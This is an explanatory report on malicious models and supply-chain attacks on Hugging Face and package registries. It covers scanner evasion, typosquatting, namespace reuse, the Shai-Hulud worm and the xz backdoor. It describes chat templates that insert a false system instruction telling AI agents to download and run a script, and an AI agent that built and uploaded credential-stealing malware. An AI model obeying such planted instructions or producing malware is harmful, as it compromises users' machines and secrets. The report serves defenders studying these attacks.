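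Attackers and researchers have repeatedly found ways past scanners. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that opened a connection for an intruder but had no "unsafe" label. The publisher had packaged them in an unusual compression format, and their pickle data broke off after the malicious code. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python runs instructions in order, so it would run the malicious code before reaching the fault. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like tests of a new method. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

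### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of these repositories contained GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories, from two accounts.

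An account called Mir2k published two of them. Each model file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs GGUF models does not read. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The models worked normally. Mir2k uploaded them with clean chat templates on November 22 and 24, then replaced the templates on November 26. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract the hidden program and start it.

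The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at people who use AI agents. When a message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that loading any of the five models did not by itself infect anyone. A person or an agent also had to run the command, so running the models under observation, as ModelShield does, would probably have found nothing. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the files.

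The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by November 27. Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, as Düzgün's article explains, although its headline calls these "victims". Many people who downloaded the models will also never have run the command. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who fetched them before November 26 received the hidden program without the template that triggers it. Publishers may also be able to inflate the figures. A malicious repository in May 2026 showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, a figure that HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes as likely artificial.

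Five is also not the total number of malicious models on the hub, because Düzgün looked only for attacks that use chat templates or the unread space in GGUF files. The scan did not cover malicious pickle files, which account for most of the attacks that other studies have found, and it could not count models that Hugging Face had already removed.

Earlier surveys of GGUF templates found even less. A 2024 analysis by Hugging Face, summarised on the project directory Ecosyste.ms, covered more than 116,000 GGUF models and found one dangerous template, a researcher's demonstration. Hodgkinson surveyed about 156,000 in January 2026 and found none. To save time, Hodgkinson downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to read the template but not to detect a program attached at the end. The same method would also have passed the Mir2k models on any day before November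 26. Rescanning at every commit, as Hugging Face does, catches this kind of delayed attack only if the scanner reads the template each time.

By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model still available that day in Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads. The copy's fingerprint (a code computed from the file's contents) matched that of the malicious file. If the two hosts had shared a list of fingerprints, Ollama could have removed the copy without analysing it.

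### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a scanner catches all five malicious repositories and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others that contain GGUF files. That sounds like an excellent scanner. But 0.1 percent of 226,305 is about 226, so it raises 231 alerts in total:

Share of alerts that are real = 5 ÷ (5 + 226) = about 2 percent.

When only one repository in 45,000 is malicious, a scanner that wrongly flags even a small share of the harmless ones will produce many more false alerts than real ones.

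| Harmless repositories wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2 | about 70% |

In Hugging Face's 2024 template analysis, a search for suspicious text flagged about 70 models, but only one model in the whole survey was dangerous.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because such a large share of their files is malicious. In the test of DITTO, about 9 percent of the files were malicious, and about 93 percent of DITTO's alerts were correct. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 Hugging Face uploads, or 0.04 percent. If DITTO scanned 105,000 pickle files and the same share were malicious, it would raise about 735 false alarms, and only about 5 percent of its alerts would be correct.

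Scanning is still worthwhile. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of the 231 alerts in the GGUF example would find all five attacks in about a working week, but could not find them by opening 226,310 repositories one at a time. The more important question is who receives the alerts. The host's trained staff can work through a list that is 98 percent false, but an ordinary user who sees warnings on one harmless model after another will learn to ignore them.

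Automatically blocking every flagged file would be unfair to publishers for the same reason. In Qin and colleagues' sample of popular repositories, Hugging Face's pickle scan had labelled 21 files "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. One had about 600,000 downloads a month. A hub that holds back flagged files therefore needs a person to review them quickly, starting with widely used models.

### Where the large counts come from

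The Next Web (2026) wrote in May that the problem of malicious models on Hugging Face "has scaled". It reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them.

The numbers come from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, which gives totals up to April 1, 2025, more than a year before the news article. The four million were model versions in 1.41 million repositories. The 352,000 were individual issues, nearly seven for each of the 51,700 flagged models. Protect AI's scanner treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". The 51,700 therefore includes models that can run code for legitimate reasons, and it does not measure how many contain an attack.

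Protect AI has this policy because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. A bank that would rather reject a hundred good models than load one bad one may want such a scanner. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, anyone, including a model's publisher, can dispute the model's label in the public database of results.

JFrog analysed all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scan had marked "unsafe" by March 2025, and concluded that more than 96 percent were false alarms. It also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it benefits from making the others look bad, but the 21 harmless files that Qin and colleagues found are also evidence of false alarms.

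Counts of malicious models get much smaller as the definition of "malicious" gets stricter. In an earlier check of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run code. Zhao and colleagues traced what the code in pickle and Keras files did and identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. In 2024, JFrog found about 100 models that performed hidden, unwanted actions, but told Ars Technica that only 10 were "truly malicious", according to a copy of the article posted by l33tdawg (2024).

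| Study | Models or repositories examined | What it counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, 2025 | 1.41 million | Any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 |
| Protect AI, earlier check | over 400,000 | Functions that can run code | 3,354 |
| Zhao and colleagues | over 705,000 | Code that the researchers judged malicious | 91 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 on Hugging Face | Harmful actions when the model runs | 41 |
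| Düzgün | 3.27 million | Malicious templates and programs hidden in GGUF files | 5 |

The studies cover different dates and file formats, so the table cannot show whether attacks are becoming more common. It does suggest that confirmed malicious models number in the tens or hundreds, while the counts in the tens of thousands are of files that could run code.

### Comparing models with packages

A total for malicious packages on npm or PyPI can't be compared directly with these model counts if it comes from reports that the registry's staff have confirmed. Comparing it with Protect AI's 51,700 would make model hubs look far more dangerous than they are, while using Düzgün's five would make them look far safer, because that scan covered only a few methods of attack.

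The number of confirmed malicious uploads is a poor measure of the number of attackers or victims, because one attacker can upload the same content many times, as timdedid did.

Detection times are easier to compare if they start and end at the same events. The reverse shell that Ali and Case found, a model that lets an intruder send commands to the victim's computer, went undetected for three days after upload and had 108 downloads by then. Düzgün published the Mir2k findings three to five days after the uploads, but only one day after the attack became active. Hugging Face dealt with the ReversingLabs models less than 24 hours after they were reported, but they had been online before the report. A registry that measures its speed from the report will look faster than one that measures from the upload.

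Users can also remain exposed after a malicious model is detected, until the host blocks downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 5, 2026) described a Hugging Face model that collected information about the user's computer and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Models are harder to scan quickly than software packages because they are larger. The GGUF repositories on Hugging Face hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. Package files are usually far smaller, and a scanner can read them in full. But model hosts have one advantage over package registries, which have to tell good code from bad in every upload because packages consist of code. A model file seldom needs to do more than rebuild the model, so a reviewer has reason to look closer at anything else it does on loading.

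### What a file scan cannot see

Some attacks keep the harmful part outside the file. JFrog describes a model that Hugging Face marked as safe but that fetched a second, malicious model when it loaded. A scanner could detect the request, but it could not assess the second model without following the link. Whoever controls the linked content can also change it after the scan, or remove it, as may have happened with the timdedid script.

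Scanners can examine a model's structure as well as its code. Some file formats store the sequence of calculations that the model performs, and JFrog and Protect AI search that sequence for steps that someone has added to change the output in certain cases. This works because the added steps are visible in the file.

If a publisher trains concealed behaviour into the weights, the behaviour leaves no similar evidence to find. In Hodgkinson's example, a reviewer who opens the chat template can read the instruction about the default password. If the publisher had instead trained the model on thousands of login systems containing that password, the template would contain no such instruction and DITTO would have nothing to trace. ModelShield would run the model but would not detect the problem, because a bad password in an answer causes no harmful request to the operating system.

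## Typosquatting, impersonation and reused names

A malicious model harms nobody until someone downloads it. Attackers often attract downloads by using a name that people already trust. They can do so in three ways:

- **Typosquatting** means publishing under a name easily mistaken for a trusted one, such as "Qvven2" (with two v's) for Qwen2.
- **Impersonation** is a false claim to be a known organisation. The name need not look like the organisation's real one. For example, an account called facebook-llama posed as Meta, whose real account is meta-llama.
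- **Namespace reuse** means registering an account name that its owner has abandoned, so that old references lead to new content.

A careful user can spot a typosquat by reading the name closely, and can catch an impersonator by following the link from the organisation's own website. Neither habit helps with a reused name, because the name is correct and old web pages may still link to it. (A thief who breaks into a live account also controls a correct name, but preventing that is a matter of login security.)

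### Measuring how similar two names are

The usual measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. Turning "Qwen2" into "Qvven2" takes two edits:

1. Replace the w with a v, which gives "Qven2".
2. Insert a second v, which gives "Qvven2".

Turning the popular name into the new one takes two edits, one to insert a character and one to replace the w. A simple checker flags any new name within a fixed distance of a popular one, such as three edits. Because two edits change a short name much more than a long one, a checker can also divide the distance by the length of the longer name. The result is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, for this pair, but only 0.05 for two edits in a name of 40 characters.

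Many misleading names contain no typing error. IQT's *bewear python typosquatting is about more than typos* describes 21 attacks on Python users that reordered words, added or removed "python", or used a similar-sounding alternative. One attacker chose "python-mongo" to imitate "pymongo". Edit distance handles such names badly, as these examples from packages and models show (ignoring capital letters):

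| Trusted name | Other name | Edit distance | What the other name is |
|---|---|---|---|
| crypto | crypt | 1 | A fake package |
| Qwen2 | Qwen3 | 1 | Alibaba's next generation of Qwen models |
| openai | open-oss | 4 | The account behind a fake OpenAI model |
| Qwen2 | qwen2-tiny | 5 | A cryptocurrency miner |
| meta-llama | facebook-llama | 7 | An impersonation of Meta |
| Qwen2 | Qwen2-finetuned | 10 | A typical name for an honest derivative |

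A limit of three edits would flag Alibaba's own new model and miss three of the four fakes. A limit of seven would catch all four but also match large numbers of unrelated short names.

A checker could instead look for a trusted name inside a longer one. That would catch qwen2-tiny, but it would also flag Qwen2-finetuned and many other honest derivatives. Publishers keep the original name to tell users which model they started from. Package registries have a milder version of this problem. Add-ons often carry the name of the tool they extend, but most new packages are separate software with their own names, whereas people on a model hub routinely retrain and republish each other's models. Honest publishers also often keep a model's exact name under their own account, for instance when they offer a compressed copy.

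A checker can reduce these false matches by looking at more than the name. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, studied packages that an earlier detector had flagged for their names but that contained no known malware. They judged 464 of 601 (77 percent) to be harmless and suspected that the other 137 were intended for future attacks. Their detector, ConfuGuard, also examines information such as a package's description, maintainers and versions, and looks for signs of a distinct purpose. This cut the false-positive rate from 77 to 13 percent. An attacker can weaken the check by copying a real project's description, so it works best against careless imitations.

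### How common misleading names are on Hugging Face

At the Internetware conference in June 2025, researchers from two Chinese universities presented the first large study of typosquatting on Hugging Face. They compared the names of about a million models with those of the 100 most downloaded, and also examined datasets and organisations:

| Type | Number examined | Squatting names found | Further finding |
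|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious or harmful traits |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, based on a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The researchers call all 1,574 models "potentially malicious", but only about 164 had suspicious or harmful traits, roughly one in every 6,200 models examined. The three percentages measure different things, so the table does not show that datasets are more dangerous than models. Someone may deliberately imitate a popular dataset without putting anything harmful in it.

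There are probably more squatting models now than the study found. It looked only for imitations of 100 models, so it would have missed a fake version of a new or moderately popular one. Hugging Face also hosted more than three times as many models by the time of Düzgün's scan.

Some of the models without suspicious traits may also have come from attackers who planned to add malware later. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 confirmed attacks on npm users and found that in 32 of them (13.3 percent) the attacker added malware five or more days after publishing the package. A harmless first version gives an attacker time to gain users, and a check of the files on the first day would find no malware.

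A single account impersonating an organisation can publish many models under that organisation's name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reports accounts that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other companies. Several of these accounts hosted malicious code. One used the name of Alshaya, a retail group, and hosted a model file that collected settings from the user's computer and sent them to an outside server. Such settings can include passwords for online services. Hugging Face's scan gave no warning about the file.

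Hugging Face lets an organisation earn a "verified" badge by proving that it controls a web domain. According to Protect AI, however, a program that fetched a model could not check whether the publisher had a badge. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found the badge on only 199 of 6,243 organisations, or 3.2 percent. Users could infer very little from a missing badge at that time, because most honest organisations lacked one too.

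### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which was then among the site's top trending models.

The fake's publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an added instruction to download the whole repository and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems. The real model needed no such step.

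The script first printed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command at any time without editing the repository, so a new scan would not have detected the change.

On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the next file, and installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

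The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before the platform disabled it. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other 10 fit neither pattern.

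The evidence on downloads is less direct, but faking them would have been easy. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain files counts as a download. By default, this is a small file containing the model's settings. Even a HEAD request counts, although it retrieves only information about the file. Reaching 244,000 downloads in 18 hours takes about four requests per second, which one computer could manage if Hugging Face did not limit or filter its requests.

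Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all files fetched from one IP address within five minutes count as one download. Under that rule, a single address could add at most about 216 downloads in 18 hours, so an attacker would have needed more than 1,100 addresses to reach 244,000. Someone who controls many computers could still do this, but it takes more effort than running a simple script.

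Nobody outside Hugging Face can determine how many of the 244,000 downloads were genuine. According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face provides logs of individual requests only as a paid extra and only to the organisation that published the model. Some real users must have found the repository at the top of the trending list, but HiddenLayer does not report how many ran the script. The Hacker News (2026) also treats the inflation as suspected, not proven. The download figure therefore cannot be used to estimate the number of victims.

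The attacker may have planned this well in advance. Some of the accounts with machine-like names also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on April 24. The repositories had names that look normal on a hub with many derivative models, including anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro and long combinations of "Qwen3.6", "Claude" and "Distilled".

A host could keep fakes like this out of its trending list by ignoring likes from new accounts, or by having a person review each repository before it reaches the top ten. The reviewer would need only a few minutes to notice that an unknown account had copied OpenAI's description and added an instruction to run a script. Few repositories reach the top ten in a day, so this would take far less work than examining every upload.

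### Imitations of Qwen2 and Llama

Researchers at Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from a campaign that began in September 2026. The repositories came from seven Hugging Face accounts, and many were disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the attacker was targeting people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards.

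The most downloaded of them, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed miners that other attackers had installed. It ran only if the user had allowed the loading software to run code from the repository, and it started before any weights loaded. Some versions let the attacker send commands to the server.

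The attacker who published "qwen2-tiny" under the account name MENXIANGYU relied on users expecting strangers to publish small versions of famous models. The account name does not resemble Alibaba's, so comparing account names would not have caught the upload. The model name contains no misspelling, and blocking "qwen2" in model names would also have blocked thousands of honest publishers.

By October 28, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, nearly 90% of the campaign's total of more than 32,000. Pluto Security's researchers warn that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. They estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, so at least some servers ran the miner. The scanners that Protect AI and JFrog provide to Hugging Face did not flag the script.

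Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out on October 31, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from another account was still available.

Automation can help attackers return even faster. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which an AI agent uploaded on November 24. It also looked like an ordinary derivative, but its files stole passwords and keys. Five hours later, the same account returned under a new name with another malicious repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the campaign that day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone other than the attacker had been infected.

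### How an abandoned name can deliver a different model

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) presents work by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers found that when a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again and create repositories with the same names as the deleted ones.

The DeepForest package shows how this could affect someone who never opens the hub. If weecology, the account that publishes its model, were deleted, the package's loader would still request weecology/deepforest-tree, and users would notice that the download failed. But if a stranger then registered weecology and uploaded files under the name deepforest-tree, the loader would fetch them without an error.

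Transferring a model before deleting the account makes the change harder to notice. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working. The redirect continues after the old account is deleted, until someone else registers the name. A new repository at the old address then takes priority over the redirect, and users see no error or interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud providers' model catalogues. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy many Hugging Face models directly, and put a green check mark beside those Google had verified would run. Several of these models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running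 it, which was isolated and had limited permissions.

They then did the same with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gained the permissions of the deployed model's environment. An attacker could have used these permissions as a first step into a customer's Azure account. The researchers removed the malicious code after each test and reported no real attacks that used this method.

Beyond these two catalogues, Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of software projects on GitHub that referred to Hugging Face models whose account names anyone could register. Some of the references were in default settings that users might never see. Kaggle, a Google-owned site that also lists models from Hugging Face, had several models with the same weakness.

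After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose publishers no longer exist. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy them. This closes most of the gap on Vertex AI, but a model can remain available for up to a day after its publisher disappears. If an attacker registers the name within that day, a check that looks only for missing accounts will not flag the model. Comparing the account's creation date with the date Google first listed the model would catch this. Saraf and Balassiano do not describe a similar change at Microsoft.

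Hugging Face still allowed people to register deleted names when the article appeared in September 2025. The researchers had discussed the problem with Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft, but wrote that the "risk still exists". Hugging Face may have changed its rule since then, but until it says so, companies should assume that someone else can register a deleted publisher's name.

### What package registries do about misleading names

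Registries have used four main remedies, though the evidence mostly concerns what each could block and seldom how many attacks it prevented.

**Reserved names.** PyPI keeps a list of names that nobody may register. It also treats names as identical if they differ only in capitalization or in whether they use hyphens, underscores or dots. AI coding assistants sometimes tell programmers to install packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name unless the registry's rules block it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 104 invented names that all five of the language models it tested produced, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm.

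PyPI's security team replied that its rules left 41 of the reported names open to registration. If the researchers reported all 88, the rules blocked slightly more than half. A reserved list works well for names someone has anticipated, but attackers can choose many others.

**Similarity checks.** According to Jiang and colleagues, npm and PyPI use the distance between names to flag packages or prevent user errors. In its first three months of use at a security company, ConfuGuard, a more thorough check, detected 301 attacks that analysts confirmed. It takes an average of 6.8 seconds per package, so a host could run it on every new name. Its false-positive rate is 13 percent, so a person should review a match before the host rejects the upload.

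**Domain-verified namespaces.** Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires publishers to prove that they control a web domain before they can use the matching package prefix. For example, only someone who controls apache.org can publish under "org.apache". This prevents false use of the exact name, but an attacker can still register a similar domain. Packages for the Go language carry web addresses in their names, and Jiang and colleagues found one at git.luolix.top/prometheus/prometheus that resembled github.com/prometheus/prometheus. An attacker could also take over a package prefix by buying a domain that its owner let expire.

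npm does not let anyone reuse a package's name and version number, even after the package is deleted. A project that requests an exact version therefore gets the original or an error. npm also replaces removed malware with placeholders, which keep those names from being reused.

These remedies would have had very different effects on the model hub cases:

| Misleading name | Similarity check | Reserved names | Ban on reusing abandoned names |
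|---|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Yes, if it compares model names as well as account names | Only if OpenAI's model names are reserved | No |
| facebook-llama/custom_code | Only if it recognises that Facebook and Meta are related | Yes, if no other account name may contain "facebook" | No |
| MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny | Only with many false matches | Only by blocking honest derivatives too | No |
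| The abandoned accounts in Unit 42's tests | No | No | Yes |

A ban on reusing abandoned names is the easiest safeguard for a hub to adopt because it requires no judgement about whether two names are similar or whether a publisher is honest. The drawbacks are that some good names stay out of use and that returning publishers must prove they own the old account. A hub could reduce these drawbacks by releasing only the names of accounts whose models nobody requests any more, which it can identify from the requests it already receives.

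Misleading derivative names are much harder to prevent. A hub could let Alibaba confirm which accounts publish official Qwen models and label all the others "unofficial", without removing any of them. To protect automated downloads as well, the download tool would have to read the label and show a warning or stop.

### What fixing a revision can and cannot prevent

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers request one exact revision of a model by its commit hash. Git calculates the hash from the files and their history, so a commit that changes any file has a different hash.

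Suppose an ecologist's program requests weecology/deepforest-tree at a particular commit. If a stranger later registers the weecology name and uploads a different model, the new repository will not contain that commit, so the request fails and the program stops instead of loading the stranger's files. Requesting a particular commit also protects against a publisher who uploads a clean model and adds malware later, as long as the developer chose the commit before the malware was added.

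The developer also has to choose the right repository. Anyone who copied the address of Open-OSS/privacy-filter and pinned its latest commit would have received the same malicious script every time, and the attacker could still have changed the commands the script fetched. The commit hash confirms that the files have not changed since the developer chose them, but it does not show who published them or whether they are safe.

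Developers who pin a model to one revision also stop receiving the publisher's corrections, so they need to review and update the revision from time to time. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano suggest scanning the model and then keeping a copy in the company's own storage. The program then keeps working even if the publisher deletes the original. Customers who deploy a model through a catalogue may not be able to choose the revision, in which case the catalogue's operator has to pin it for them.

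## Checking who publishes

To judge whether a publisher deserves trust, hosts rely on publisher vetting, which is any check on who may publish, from a confirmed email address to a review by a person. Vetting can establish four separate facts:

- **Control:** the person using the account is its owner. PyPI and npm use two-factor login to check this.
- **Identity:** the owner is who they claim to be. Maven Central's proof of domain ownership is a partial check.
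- **Source:** the upload came from the code that the publisher names. Several registries check this with trusted publishing and signed provenance.
- **Content:** a person has looked at the upload. CRAN and Debian, a Linux distribution, do this for new packages.

Checking that publishers control their accounts protects users from someone who steals an honest publisher's account. It doesn't stop attackers who open their own accounts, because they pass the check. The fake Privacy Filter, the Qwen2 imitations and the Mir2k models all appear to have come from accounts the attackers opened themselves, so a model hub gains more from examining what new accounts upload than from securing their logins.

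### Two-factor login and stolen tokens

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof, such as a code from a phone app or a physical security key. In February 2022, npm began requiring it from maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents, meaning other packages that rely on them. By November of that year, the rule covered packages with more than 1 million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. Since January 1, 2024, PyPI has required two-factor login from everyone who uploads files or manages a project.

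Security keys are a stronger second factor than codes. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks on its accounts and 76 percent of targeted ones, while security keys stopped all of them. A person can type a code into a fake login page, but a security key checks the site's address and does not work on a fake one. In September 2025, an attacker used a fake npm page to get a password and a code from a maintainer of chalk and debug, two of npm's most downloaded packages.

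Automated systems create another gap. They usually publish with an access token, a long secret string that replaces the login, so a thief who copies the token may never need the second factor. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm later that month, spread this way:

1. The attacker takes over a maintainer's account and releases a new version of a popular package with a malicious script inside.
2. A developer installs the package. The script runs and searches the computer for tokens and passwords.
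3. If the script finds an npm token, it adds itself to the other packages that the developer can publish and releases new versions of them.
4. Other developers install those versions, and the process repeats.

GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub also promised to limit publishing tokens to seven days, require a second factor for releases from a developer's own computer, and phase out phone-app codes in favour of methods that resist phishing.

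The worm came back in November. CyberScoop reported that this version infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 GitHub repositories in less than 24 hours. More waves followed in 2026. Some may have come from imitators, because someone published the worm's source code on May 12. The August wave began with the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with more than 600 million downloads a month. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, the packages it reached together have more than 1.3 billion downloads a month.

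| Start of wave | How the attacker got in | Packages infected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Maintainers' accounts | over 500 | GitHub |
| November 2025 | Stolen credentials | almost 500 | CyberScoop |
| May 11, 2026 | A weakness in one project's automated build | 169 on npm | Unit 42 |
| May 19, 2026 | One maintainer's account | 323 | Unit 42 |
| June 1, 2026 | A Red Hat employee's GitHub account | at least 32 | Unit 42 |
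| August 4, 2026 | The keyv maintainer | over 400 | Elastic Security Labs |

Unit 42 found that the May 11 version of the worm checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the victim's personal files if it didn't. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* therefore advises victims of the August wave to remove the malware before they cancel anything.

npm added two relevant protections before August. Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to turn on staged publishing, which holds each new version until an owner approves it with a second factor. Since June, npm has also blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after they change their email address or use a recovery code. GitHub describes both changes but gives no count of attacks that they have stopped.

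Sonatype counted 2,225 infected versions in the August wave. With staged publishing, which is optional, an attacker who had only a stolen token could not have released any of them without a person's approval. Most of the affected maintainers had therefore presumably not turned it on.

### What signed provenance shows

Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token. The owner of a package tells the registry once which code repository and which automated build may publish it. When the build runs, the build service gives it a signed statement that identifies the repository and the build. If the statement matches the owner's setting, the registry grants short-lived permission to publish. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023, RubyGems in December 2023, crates.io and npm in July 2025, and NuGet in September 2025. Publishers choose whether to use it.

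The build can also attach signed provenance, which records the repository, code version and build that produced the package. A user's software can check the signature and reject a package built elsewhere. This would have helped users during the first Shai-Hulud wave if their software required provenance, because a worm on a developer's laptop cannot produce a record from the project's official build.

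On May 11, 2026, an attacker got around this by taking over the official build of TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. The attacker proposed a change to the public code, and an automated check ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it. That code left altered files in a shared store that the release build also used.

Eight hours later, a maintainer made an ordinary change that started the release build. The altered files copied the build's publishing permission from the computer's memory and sent it to npm. Within six minutes, the attacker published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. Akamai points out that every earlier wave had started with a stolen credential.

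All 84 files had valid provenance. The record correctly showed that TanStack's release build had produced them, but it could not show that someone had tampered with the build first.

At TanStack, according to Unit 42, the permission to publish came from the release build on the main branch, which npm would have trusted even under a stricter setting. Unit 42 still blames a loose setting, because npm trusted TanStack's whole repository rather than one specific build on a protected branch (a version of the code that people can change only with approval). That explanation fits the Red Hat case of June 1 better, because the attacker there pushed unreviewed commits and published from them, and a stricter setting would probably have refused to publish from those commits.

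Staged publishing had a better chance of stopping the TanStack attack. The build's tests had failed, so its normal publishing step never ran. A maintainer who then found 84 files waiting for approval would have had good reason to refuse them.

Provenance is harder to apply to models than to software packages. An automated service can build a package from its public code in minutes, and another service can repeat the build and compare the results. A large model takes weeks to train on private machines, often with data that the developer has not released. A signed record could confirm whose machines produced the weights, but no outsider could check the weights by repeating the training.

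A hub could make compressed copies and format conversions itself, because these start from a public model and take little computing. It could then sign a record that links each copy to its original, so users could tell a genuine small version of Qwen2 from a fake like qwen2-tiny.

### The xz backdoor and earned trust

Proof of identity gives limited assurance about a publisher. Maven Central's domain rule confirms that a publisher controls a web address, but users learn little from this about who the publisher is and nothing about what they intend. Even a publisher with a long public record of good work may be untrustworthy.

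xz is a compression tool that nearly every Linux system includes. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was a volunteer. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to send Collin useful improvements. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for another maintainer. Collin gave Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Tan was releasing new versions.

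In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions of xz with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz and published a warning on March 29.

Two-factor login could not have helped, because Tan was the real owner of the account. Checking legal identity might have discouraged a lone attacker, but a group that can spend more than two years preparing can probably also obtain documents or recruit someone who has them.

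Provenance would have made the attack harder. Tan hid most of the malicious code inside test files in the public repository, but put the step that activated it only in the release archives that Linux distributions download. An automated build from the public repository would have left that step out, so Tan would have had to add it to the repository, where other programmers could read it, though they had already missed the code in the test files.

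Debian's reviewers did not catch the backdoor either. They review a package when it first enters the distribution, mainly checking its licence and contents, and leave later versions to its maintainer. xz had been in Debian for many years. The infected versions reached Debian's development branches but not the stable release that most servers use, because new versions spend months in testing first.

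The waiting period protected far more people than the review did. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, has used a shorter waiting period, proposing releases only once they are at least three days old, except for security fixes. Three days is long enough to avoid a worm that researchers notice within hours, but it would not have helped with xz, which went undetected for about five weeks.

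### Human review and the ClawHub attacks

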